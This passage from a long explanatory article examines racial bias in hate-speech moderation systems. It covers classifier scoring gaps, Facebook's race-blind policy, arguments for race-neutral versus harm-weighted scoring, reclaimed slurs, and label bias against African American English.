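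The models also gave very different hate scores to slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". For anti-Black slurs, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. For slurs against white people, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring systems reached 0.955. The choice of system can therefore affect the score more than the race the slur targets.

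Some of the hostile phrases change meaning with the group they target. "Are diluting our heritage" is a familiar complaint about immigrants and minorities but an odd one about white Americans, so a lower score for "whites" in that sentence might be correct. Like Rozado's test, this one had no human ratings to check that against, but Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers are now comparing the systems' scores with people's judgements.

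### Newer models and comments about Black people

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compares language models' judgements with human ratings. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 5,990 real social media comments. At least four people had already rated each comment, and at least three-quarters of them agreed on which group it targeted. People and models answered the same ten questions, such as whether the comment insulted the group, dehumanised it or called for violence.

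The researchers used a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of an exam from the strictness of the examiner. Here the examiner is a language model choosing between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "neither":

log(odds of the more hateful answer) = *θ* − *δ* − *τ* − *α* − *β*

- *θ* is how hateful the comment is, according to the human ratings.
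- *δ* is how hard it is to get a "yes" to the question. A call for genocide, for example, is rarer than an insult.
- *τ* is the size of the step between the two answers.
- *α* is the language model's general threshold. A higher value means that it sees hate less readily.
- *β* is the extra threshold that it applies to comments about a particular group.

If a model applied the same standard to every group, *β* would be zero for all of them. Sachdeva and Boudol report *β* as an odds ratio, *e* to the power of *β*. For example, if a model would normally have even odds of choosing the more hateful answer, a ratio of 1.25 for comments about a group lowers those odds to 1 to 1.25, so the probability falls from 50 percent to 44 percent.

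Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 had ratios that differed significantly from 1. All nine models labeled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. For comments about Black people, the models that scored lower on a general capability test all applied the label more readily, while the more capable models generally applied it less readily.

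If this pattern holds, switching to a more capable model could reduce over-moderation of posts about Black people but leave up more of the abuse aimed at them. More capable models don't necessarily miss more of this abuse than people do, because the group thresholds are relative to each model's general threshold, and all nine models had a lower general threshold for hate than the median human rater. Wang and Song's identity-swap test, described earlier, also found no clear excess of missed hate against Black people in four other recent models.

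Each group had its own set of comments, and these sets may differ in ways the human ratings don't capture. Any double standard in those ratings also carries over to the results.

### Why anti-white posts are hard to judge

Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, measured how hard such decisions are. He showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a policy similar to Twitter's. Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4) judged the same pairs. He timed the people and counted the tokens, or pieces of text, in the models' reasoning.

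People took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one, which is unsurprising because the most obvious difference between the posts was gone. Among these pairs, people were slowest when neither post had an offensive term and when both had anti-white language. Grok also used the most effort on pairs with anti-white language, which were among the hardest for o3 too. Gemini used the most effort on pairs with a generic insult.

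One explanation is that people and models can't easily tell whether anti-white language breaks a hate speech policy. They may find little difference between two anti-white posts, much as they would between two posts with no offensive term. The study measured effort, not scores or flag rates, so it doesn't show that people or models treated anti-white posts more leniently.

### Facebook changes its mind

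For years, Facebook tried to treat every race alike. In 2017 it removed a post by Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, that began "All white people are racist", and disabled her account for a week. It left up a post in which Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (MPR News, 2017), a ProPublica investigation, explained why. The rules protected whole races, religions and sexes, but not most subgroups. They covered white people and white men, but not "radicalized" Muslims. They also didn't cover Black children, because age wasn't a protected trait.

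By 2020 Facebook's staff had evidence against "race-blind" moderation. In *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported from internal documents that these practices had made the company more vigilant about slurs against white users, while it deleted innocuous posts by people of colour. According to The Independent, Facebook's system had given "white people are stupid" the same numerical rating as antisemitic or racist slurs.

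Facebook then began to change its software to focus on what it called "the worst of the worst", including slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and multiracial people. Dawn's *Facebook reviews 'race-blind' hate speech policy* reported that Facebook now classed slurs against white people and men as "low-sensitivity" and that its software no longer deleted them automatically. Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech* reported that the change was expected to result in about 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

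Facebook's researchers had wanted to go further, and in 2019 they asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts, then used the results to recommend ways of curbing the worst ones. According to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), executives rejected the recommendations because they feared a backlash from "conservative partners" and a system that would protect some vulnerable groups more than others. People familiar with the decision told the Washington Post that the resulting half-measures left minorities more likely to see racist language, as the Press Herald reported. These accounts rely on leaked documents and unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check how Facebook did the research.

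In January 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, loosened its rules on hateful content, especially about immigration and gender. It also announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. Facebook had taken a similar approach to insults against white people and men in 2020, but the new policy covers insults against everyone. If Meta counts "Black people are stupid" as a mild violation, its software may now leave up both that post and the same insult to white people, which would make the treatment more equal only by reducing protection for Black people.

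In *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, Thakur (2026) criticises Meta for choosing race-neutral systems and suggests the company did so to avoid conservative criticism or align itself with the Trump administration. Thakur wants platforms to take race into account.

### The case for identical scores

Rozado and Thakur stand on opposite sides of a dispute about what a fair moderation system would do with insults. The case for race-neutral scoring can take this form:

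1. Everyone has a claim not to face insults because of their race.
2. This claim belongs to each individual, and it is no weaker if other people of the same race are well off.
3. "White people are stupid" and "Black people are stupid" insult people because of their race, in the same words.
4. The score should depend on how badly a text violates the claim in premise 1.
5. So the two sentences should get the same score.

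Rozado makes this argument briefly, calling differential treatment based on traits such as sex or ethnicity a "slippery slope" and, in most cases, deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies. Race-neutral scoring also has the practical advantage that anyone with access to a system can check for it with a substitution test.

### The case for weighing harm

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of moderation:

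1. Platforms should moderate insults in order to prevent harm.
2. The harm an insult does depends partly on what else its targets face, such as discrimination, threats and frequent repetition of the same insult.
3. Some racial groups face much more of this than others.
4. So the same words can do more harm to one group than to another.
5. Platforms should act more readily where the harm is greater.

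Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as an act of discrimination that helps to deny its targets equal rights and opportunities. By that definition, an insult to a dominant group may be rude without being hate speech. Arisha Hatch of the civil rights organisation Color of Change welcomed Facebook's 2020 plans because they took "power and historical dynamics into account". Thakur objects that race-neutral platforms treat everyone the same although society does not.

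### Two sentences

"___ people are stupid" has the same literal meaning whichever race fills the blank. The first argument requires the same score for every race, which is how Facebook's old system seems to have worked. Under the second, removing the version about Black people takes priority because it repeats a claim long used to justify slavery and segregation, while the version about white people can wait until someone reports it. Interpreting the sentence more accurately would not resolve this conflict.

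The sentence "___ people need to go back to where they came from" is based on one of the phrases in Fasching and Lelkes's test. It denies that Asian Americans belong in their own country when it is aimed at them, but when it is aimed at white Americans, it is more likely to be a retort to people who say such things to others. The second argument therefore supports a higher score when the target is Asian. Defenders of the first argument can agree once they consider what the sentence means, because the same words express a different insult for each target and premise 3 therefore fails.

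### Replies on both sides

Supporters of race-neutral scoring can object that the harm argument bases a person's protection on their group's average. A white teenager bullied by classmates for being white, for example, gets less protection because other white people are doing well. Defenders of the harm argument can reply that a platform can't know each target's circumstances, so it has to rely on averages when it deletes posts automatically, and that the teenager can still report the post.

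A group's position also varies by country. Chinese people are the majority in China but a minority in Indonesia, where rioters have targeted them. A single set of weights worldwide would be wrong in many places. Platforms could set weights for each country, but they would then have to rank the groups in each one, and every ranking would be open to political pressure.

Supporters of weighing harm can reply that every hate speech policy already favours some groups. OpenAI's definition treats hateful content about chess players as harassment rather than hate, and a natural reason for protecting race but not chess is that racial hatred has done far more damage. If history can decide which traits deserve protection, it seems arbitrary to ignore it when comparing races. Supporters of race-neutral rules can answer that protecting race as a trait differs from favouring particular races, because everyone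 has a race and a rule against racial insults can protect everyone.

They can also point to Facebook's race-blind system, which reportedly deleted innocuous posts by people of colour while closely policing slurs against white people. But deleting an innocuous post is a mistake under either standard, and Facebook could have tried to correct it without treating insults to white people as less serious. The reported findings on severity are stronger evidence against neutrality. If abuse of people of colour is worse on average, a system that gives mild insults and severe slurs the same rating will fail them more often. Even then, one remedy is to rate slurs as more severe than mild insults, whichever race they target.

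The harm argument for giving mild insults against white people a lower priority shouldn't extend to threats. "White people need to be exterminated" could encourage violence whatever the position of white people in society.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are factual. Researchers could test whether the same insult does more harm to Black people than to white people, for example by tracking targets' health or whether they keep posting. They could also measure whether race-neutral rules delete more harmless posts by people of colour. Facebook's survey asked users to rank posts, which shows how bad people think a post is but doesn't answer the first question, about its effect on targets. Thakur cites a survey in which about three-quarters of Americans agreed that people of colour face at least some discrimination. This suggests wide support for part of premise 3 of the harm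 argument, but it isn't evidence about premise 2.

Other disagreements are moral, and people can't settle them with accuracy figures. Even if everyone accepted the same facts, they could still differ over whether a platform owes equal protection to each person or more protection to those at greater risk, and over how many harmless posts it is acceptable to delete for each additional insult removed.

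Neither argument justifies the order Rozado found. Race-neutral scoring would leave no gap between "Blacks" and "Whites", and weighing harm gives no reason to protect "Whites" more than "Native Americans". A platform could weigh harm without unequal scores by giving the same insult the same score for every race and publishing a lower threshold for automatic removal when the target is at greater risk. People who object could then argue with a stated policy instead of inferring one from thousands of test sentences.

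## Racial slurs used by the people they were aimed at

Unlike the word "Black", a racial slur expresses contempt for the group it names. Some members of the group reclaim the slur by using it among themselves to express solidarity or pride. What the slur expresses therefore depends on who says it, to whom and why, and a moderation system that receives only the text may have none of this information.

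Four short posts with the n-word, a slur for Black people, show how much the use can vary:

| Use | Example | What the author is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | "We don't want [n-word]s on this street" | Attacking Black people |
| Reclaimed | "Happy birthday, my [n-word], love you" | Greeting a friend, if both are Black |
| Quotation | "He called me a [n-word] and drove off" | Reporting what someone else said |
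| Counter-speech | "Calling him a [n-word] is racist, take it down" | Objecting to someone else's slur |

The first post is hateful no matter who wrote it. The second could be an insult if it came from a white stranger. The last two contain the slur only because someone else used it, so a platform that removes them punishes a victim of racism or someone defending a victim. A classifier that has learned to associate the slur with toxicity may flag all four.

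*Whose Words Hurt?* reports two studies in which people judged how offensive they found statements that were descriptive on the surface. Both conservatives and progressives took into account whether the speaker belonged to the group in question.

Reclaimed words also differ in how acceptable it is for outsiders to use them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie between members but remains unacceptable as a name for the group, as with the n-word. A moderation system can treat "queer" much like any other identity term, but it would miss a lot of abuse if it treated the n-word the same way.

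### What Black annotators would report

Chance and colleagues collected 300 posts, 100 each with the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). They chose posts that Detoxify, an open-source classifier, had scored either high or low for attacks on identity. People from the targeted groups then labelled the posts, with six annotators for the n-word. The researchers recruited annotators through Black in AI and similar networks, so the annotators were not typical social media users.

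The annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech. They answered once on the assumption that the author belonged to the targeted group and once on the assumption that the author didn't. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for identity attack. The average differences were:

| Slur | If the author belongs to the group | If the author is an outsider |
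|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts with the n-word were close to what Black annotators wanted for non-Black authors, but far from what they wanted for Black authors. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40, not even one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. Perspective also made mistakes unrelated to reclamation. One post about smoking used a British word for cigarettes that is also a short form of the f-slur, and Perspective scored it 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it.

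However, the annotators often disagreed with each other. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.05 for whether a use of the n-word was pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, and −0.025 when the researchers merged the two kinds of reclamation. Agreement on whether to report a Black author's post was only slightly higher, at 0.17.

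Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post with the b-word mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another considered nonsense. In interviews, annotators also described different personal histories with the slurs. Six other Black annotators might therefore have labeled the n-word posts quite differently.

### Nine systems and 300 posts

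In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same posts to test possible replacements for Perspective. They compared four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a model they call WildChat) with Perspective, the older baseline.

They asked whether each system could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. Only some of the systems can answer that question directly, so Chance and Chang converted the other outputs:

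| System | What it returns | When it counts as answering "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | A label and an explanation | The model chooses that label |
| ShieldGemma | The probability that a text breaks a written policy | The probability is above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe or unsafe, with a category of harm | The text is unsafe |
| WildGuard | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | The request is harmful |
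| Perspective | A score for identity attack | The score is above 0.7 |

The audit reports scores, labels and written explanations for OpenAI's endpoint. The endpoint normally returns only scores, so the scores are easier to interpret than the labels and explanations.

#### Agreement near zero

Chance and Chang compared the systems' answers with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

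About 59 percent of the posts count as reclaimed. A model that labeled a random 59 percent of them as reclaimed would agree with the annotators about 52 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and were highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system scored below zero except Llama 3.1, which reached 0.04.

Accuracy was also poor. Labelling every post as reclaimed use would be correct 59 percent of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint did better, both with extra instructions. Specialised moderation models were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones.

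Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The kappas are weak evidence for this because agreement among the annotators ranks the slurs in the same order. With the two kinds of reclamation merged, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.025 for the n-word. If annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, their majority vote is close to random, and even an excellent model couldn't match it reliably.

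Two features of the labels add to the problem. When annotators judged whether a slur was reclaimed, they assumed the author belonged to the group it targets, but the basic prompt for the general-purpose models didn't mention this assumption. A model could reasonably call a post derogatory because an outsider might have written it. The audit also counts a post as derogatory whenever it doesn't reclaim the slur. "He called me a [n-word] and drove off" doesn't reclaim the slur, so a system that correctly treats it as harmless could be marked wrong.

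#### The systems that flagged nearly everything

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, for all three slurs, and nearly every derogatory one. It therefore did not separate the two uses, whichever labels are right. But WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and these posts aren't requests, so the result is mainly a warning against using it to moderate social media.

Llama Guard 3 did little better with the n-word and the f-word, flagging reclaimed uses of both at high rates. The stated reason was almost always hate, and the reasons differed little between reclaimed and derogatory posts. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics. Chance and Chang argue that this definition, read faithfully, would exclude reclaimed slurs.

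OpenAI's endpoint often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, and it scored many derogatory posts with the b-word close to zero. These results matter more for current moderation than the others because OpenAI still offers the same model. The other models tested are several generations old, and some newer ones may do better.

Similar failures have affected LGBTQ+ users. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes how Dorn and Kezar tested five language models on non-derogatory uses of anti-LGBTQ+ slurs. When queer people used the slurs in a positive or neutral way, the models were in some cases right less than 24 percent of the time. Reclaimed slurs also accounted for most of the false positives about Black people from GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the 2026 models described earlier.

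#### Fewer words for Black reclamation

Chance and Chang also looked for the most characteristic words in the models' explanations. When models classified a use of the f-word as reclaimed, the explanations often included "LGBTQ" and "relationships". For the b-word, they included "affectionately", "playful" and "empowerment". Explanations for the n-word were more generic, with words such as "communities" and "agency", and seldom named Black people. One model used "African", which is not how Black Americans usually refer to themselves. The word "Black" became characteristic only after Chance and Chang prompted the models to assume that the author belonged to the group.

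The models' explanations used a wider range of words for the harm slurs do than for how communities use them, and the difference was greatest for the n-word. The models' training may have included fewer clear discussions of Black reclamation, but the audit can't test this. Some of the word counts also come from very few explanations. In one set of results, Gemma 2 labelled only three uses of the n-word as reclaimed. A model could also recognise a friendly greeting between Black friends without being able to explain it well.

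### Adding a definition

Platforms can change the written policy in a language model's prompt, so the obvious remedy is to tell the model about reclamation. Chance and Chang tried this with ShieldGemma by adding a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. If ShieldGemma could apply the exception correctly, its scores would fall for reclaimed posts and stay the same for derogatory ones. The average changes were:

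| Posts | Reclaimed | Derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

For the n-word, the added line lowered both kinds of score by almost the same amount. A platform could get nearly the same result without a definition by raising its threshold from 0.50 to about 0.64. The platform would then remove fewer reclaimed posts but miss more hate.

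ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but that doesn't necessarily mean it got better at telling reclaimed posts from others. Most of the posts count as reclaimed, so a system that flags too many posts will usually score higher if it flags fewer of any kind. Calling every post reclaimed would give an F1 of 0.74. The unreliable labels for the n-word are also a problem, because random labels would make the two averages similar even if ShieldGemma had applied the exception perfectly.

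Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt for the general-purpose models. Most of the answers that Gemma 2 changed became correct. Llama 3.1 and WildChat more often changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The new prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, as the annotators had, so any improvement could have come from that assumption rather than the definitions.

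The definitions did change the models' explanations, which repeated words from the new prompt whether the models called a slur reclaimed or derogatory. "Identity", "pride" and "camaraderie" became typical of explanations for calling a slur reclaimed, while "reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations for calling the n-word derogatory.

The models also had to choose among eight contexts for each slur, including quotation and counter-speech. When the models were given definitions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35 to 40 percent and Gemma 2's from 25 to 41 percent. WildChat's fell from 28 to 5 percent, which is worse than random guessing. For the n-word, the annotators' agreement on context was slightly below chance, so low accuracy is again hard to interpret.

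The audit tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard only with their standard settings. Chance and Chang consider them impossible to steer and argue that platforms should prefer systems whose policy they can read and change. But Llama Guard's prompt contains its list of harm categories, and the audit doesn't show whether rewriting that list would help. A more detailed policy, or examples written by Black users, might work better than a short definition.

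### Showing the model who is speaking

All the systems in the audit had to judge a slur from the text alone. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) gave more information to models that can read both text and images. The models judged invented social media posts against a hate speech policy, and Davidson compared their decisions with people's.

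The method is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a post independently to separate their effects. Davidson describes how he made the posts in the companion study of reasoning effort discussed earlier. Each post's author was a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman, a white man or anonymous. A first name, a username and a computer-generated face indicated the author's race and gender, while anonymous accounts had two-character names and a default picture. The posts varied in topic, swearing, replies and number of likes, and could contain one of six insults or none. Davidson used the n-word ending in "-er" as the racist slur and the version ending in "-a" as the reclaimed one. All the combinations produced 210,000 posts.

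This design can separate sensitivity to context from simple racial bias. Suppose a model considers these shares of posts to be violations:

| Post | Black author | White author |
|---|---|---|
| No slur, model 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Reclaimed slur, model 1 | 30% | 60% |
| No slur, model 2 | 20% | 10% |
| Reclaimed slur, model 2 | 70% | 60% |

Model 1 treats authors differently by race only when they use a slur whose meaning depends on the speaker. Model 2 is harsher on Black authors whatever they write, which is bias. A test that included only posts with slurs would show that both models respond to race, but not whether they also do so when race is irrelevant.

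Davidson found that larger, more advanced models could take context into account in ways that closely matched human judgement. But racial and other demographic biases remained, as did biases about particular words, especially in smaller models. An earlier version of the study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* (Davidson, 2024), tested only GPT-4o. The race of a post's author affected the model's decisions about both racist language and reclaimed slurs. Its decisions varied less with context when the signs of identity were only written or only visual.

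These results suggest that some of the failures in Chance and Chang's audit came from missing information rather than an inability to identify reclaimed uses. Both studies tested GPT-4o. When it was given only the text, its answers about the n-word agreed with Black annotators' labels slightly less than expected by chance. When it was also told who was speaking, its answers reflected the norm that Black people can use the word in ways others can't. But the two studies used different posts and questions, so the difference can't all be attributed to identity information.

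The experiments also made the speaker's race unusually clear. Davidson chose the ten first names that Americans most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender, along with matching faces, whereas many real accounts use a cartoon picture and a joke name. Because people only compared pairs of posts, their choices can show whether identity affected how they ranked posts, but not how many they would remove.

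### Should a platform use the speaker's race?

The argument for using the speaker's race is that the same words can be an insult from one person and a greeting from another. A system without information about the speaker has to treat both alike, so it will either remove some greetings or leave up some insults. A system that ignores race can still favor one error over the other. Perspective scored the n-word roughly as Black annotators wanted it scored when non-Black people used it, so Black users' own uses were scored as too toxic.

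One objection is practical. Platforms seldom know a user's race, so they would have to guess it from names, photos or past posts. Suppose 1,000 posts use the n-word as a greeting, and Black people wrote 800 of them. A platform wants to remove only the other 200, and its guesses about race are right 90 percent of the time for both groups:

| Policy | Posts by Black authors removed | Posts by others left up |
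|---|---|---|
| Remove all | 800 | 0 |
| Leave all up | 0 | 200 |
| Guess the author's race | 80 | 20 |

Guessing authors' race from their names and photos makes the fewest mistakes in total. But the 80 Black authors who lost their posts would mostly be people whose names or faces were unlike those the system classifies as Black, and they would have to prove their race to appeal. Anyone who wants to post the slur could also get past the system by using a photo of a Black person, real or computer-generated.

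Even if a platform could estimate every user's race accurately, doing so would create sensitive records that it could leak, sell or hand to a government. The platform would also have to decide who counts as Black, including among people of mixed heritage. Someone who believes that moderation should be race-neutral can accept that the n-word has different meanings from different speakers and still object to a company sorting its users by race.

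Even knowing an author's race for certain wouldn't settle many cases. Black people can use the n-word to demean each other, and the annotators often disagreed about what to report even when they assumed that the author was Black. Reclaimed slurs can also affect listeners. *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which reclaimed anti-gay slurs worsened gay listeners' mood and made some heterosexual listeners less sensitive to ordinary hate speech. The n-word may have different effects, but a platform can't assume that reclaimed use is harmless to everyone.

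Platforms often don't need to know an author's race because other information is more useful. In Chance and colleagues' data, whether a post was derogatory and whether the author aimed the slur at themselves were among the best predictors of whether annotators would report it. When annotators considered a post derogatory, the author's group made little difference to whether they would report it. A system can therefore remove clear attacks without knowing who wrote them. When a slur appears in a friendly greeting, the system can look at the conversation, including anything the author has chosen to say about their own identity, or wait for a complaint from the person addressed, who is more likely to know the author.

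Chance and Chang recommend sending posts to human reviewers when the meaning depends on the speaker, and giving the affected communities a role in writing the rules. Reviewers would still disagree, as the annotators did, but they could read the thread and ask for an explanation.

The evidence favours this approach over guessing race from names and faces. It also suggests that platforms should control what information a model receives, as well as its instructions. Davidson found that prompts could make models more sensitive to context but couldn't eliminate that sensitivity. A platform that wants race-blind decisions therefore has to remove the author's name and photo before the model receives the post, because telling the model to ignore them isn't reliable.

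## Whose judgement the training labels record

Adding harmless text about a group helps a classifier less if people mislabel some of it as toxic. In the earlier worked example, 5,000 extra harmless comments with term A lowered a neutral sentence's score from 0.60 to 0.10. If raters had wrongly marked 20 percent of those comments as toxic, it would have fallen only to 0.27. Adding more comments with the same error rate could never bring it below 0.20.

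In 2017, Google found that the labels used to train Perspective were accurate and attributed the model's bias to a shortage of harmless comments in the training data. Two years later, researchers found signs that the labels in several other datasets were biased, at least for tweets written in African American English.

### Tweets in African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, so "She at the library studying" is correct AAE. Some words that sound rude to outsiders are ordinary in AAE. In December 2018, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, although an AAE speaker can mean the same thing by both.

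In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two sets of labelled tweets often used to train classifiers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data to recognise words typical of Black and white neighbourhoods. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have called it "offensive" in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35), and no single word accounted for either correlation.

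The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and measured how often it wrongly applied these labels:

| Training set and label | AAE tweets | Tweets in white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger set, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These error rates are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. If raters marked some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true error rates for AAE could be even higher.

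The bias carried over to new tweets. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 39 percent for AAE tweets and 19 percent for white-aligned ones. When Sap and colleagues grouped tweets by the race users reported in a survey, the gap narrowed to 20 percent for Black users and 14 percent for white users, as one would expect if many Black users seldom tweet in AAE. Both comparisons assume that tweets are equally toxic on average in each group, which the study didn't test.

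A correlation between dialect and labels doesn't prove that raters misjudged the tweets. Both datasets came partly from searches for slurs and insults, so their AAE tweets weren't typical. Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets.

#### Telling raters about the author

To test the raters directly, Sap and colleagues had three groups of paid workers label the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated each tweet. For the AAE tweets, the shares who answered "yes" were:

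| Information the raters had | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race of the author | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. The tweets were the same, so the way researchers had collected them can't explain the change. The choice of question made a larger difference than the extra information, so a dataset's labels also depend on which question its makers ask.

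However, the experiment gave both informed groups a fact about the author and also told them that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Their instructions named the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" as harmless in AAE or from Black speakers. The third group's instructions also warned that workers whose answers differed greatly from what the researchers wanted might get fewer tasks. Some raters may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. About three-quarters of the raters were white, and the study had no separate panel of AAE speakers to show which set of labels was closer to their own judgement.

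Jigsaw's chief operating officer told Fortune that the company was working with the researchers to improve Perspective. He did not say where Jigsaw's own raters came from (Vanian, 2019, *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*).

### Five datasets and two words

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested five sets of labelled tweets, including versions of the two above. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each set and applied it to tweets by users whose language was typical of Black or white neighbourhoods. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word ending in "-a", and then only tweets that contained the b-word.

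Each ratio in the table is the share of Black-aligned tweets that received a label divided by the share of white-aligned tweets that did. A ratio of 2 means the classifier applied the label to Black-aligned tweets at twice the rate.

| Label, and who labelled the training data | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with the b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, researchers | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
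| Sexism, feminist and anti-racism activists | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Harassment, researchers | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hate speech, paid workers (smaller set) | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Offensive, paid workers (smaller set) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Hate speech, paid workers (larger set) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Abusive, paid workers (larger set) | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the gaps shrank when the comparison was limited to tweets containing the same word, and a few reversed. Much of the overall gap therefore seems to come from a few words, such as the n-word ending in "-a", which was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. The labels may still be biased, because the raters may have been wrong to treat those words as offensive.

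Better-informed raters did not clearly solve the problem. The classifier trained on the activists' labels called Black-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. Raters may also have known little about American speech of any kind. Forty-eight percent of the workers who labelled the largest dataset were in Venezuela, and its makers did not examine whether this affected the labels.

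Davidson and colleagues had no labels for the tweets they tested, so they couldn't rule out a real difference in how often the two groups of users were abusive. Subject matter may also play a part. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020), a follow-up study of the largest dataset, found that some topics were both more typical of African American English (AAE) and more likely to be labelled abusive.

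### A 2025 test of toxic-bert

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a similar comparison on toxic-bert, an open-source classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition. He reports that it scored AAE as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". The average scores in the paper give ratios of 1.9 and 8.7:

| Score | AAE | Standard American English |
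|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |

The ratio for identity hate is large mainly because the score for standard English is close to zero. The difference in scores is only 0.04, compared with 0.13 for toxicity.

Ghimire used 10,000 tweets in each dialect, which is plenty for estimating an average, but he didn't match them by topic or swearing. The gap in obscenity scores suggests that swearing accounts for some of the gap in toxicity. The median toxicity score for African American English was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets raised the average. Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and relied on a program rather than a linguist to identify their dialect.

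A stricter test would compare sentences that differ only in dialect, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". Ghimire built a public website that offers such pairs, but his averages come from unmatched tweets. He attributes the gap in scores to a shortage of African American English (AAE) in the training data. He may be right, but skewed labels would also raise the scores of AAE tweets, and his test can't separate the two causes.

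Language models can show a similar bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. A test that swaps race terms would miss this bias. The paper also cites a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These models were about 4 percent less accurate on average for text in African American English.

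### Raters' beliefs

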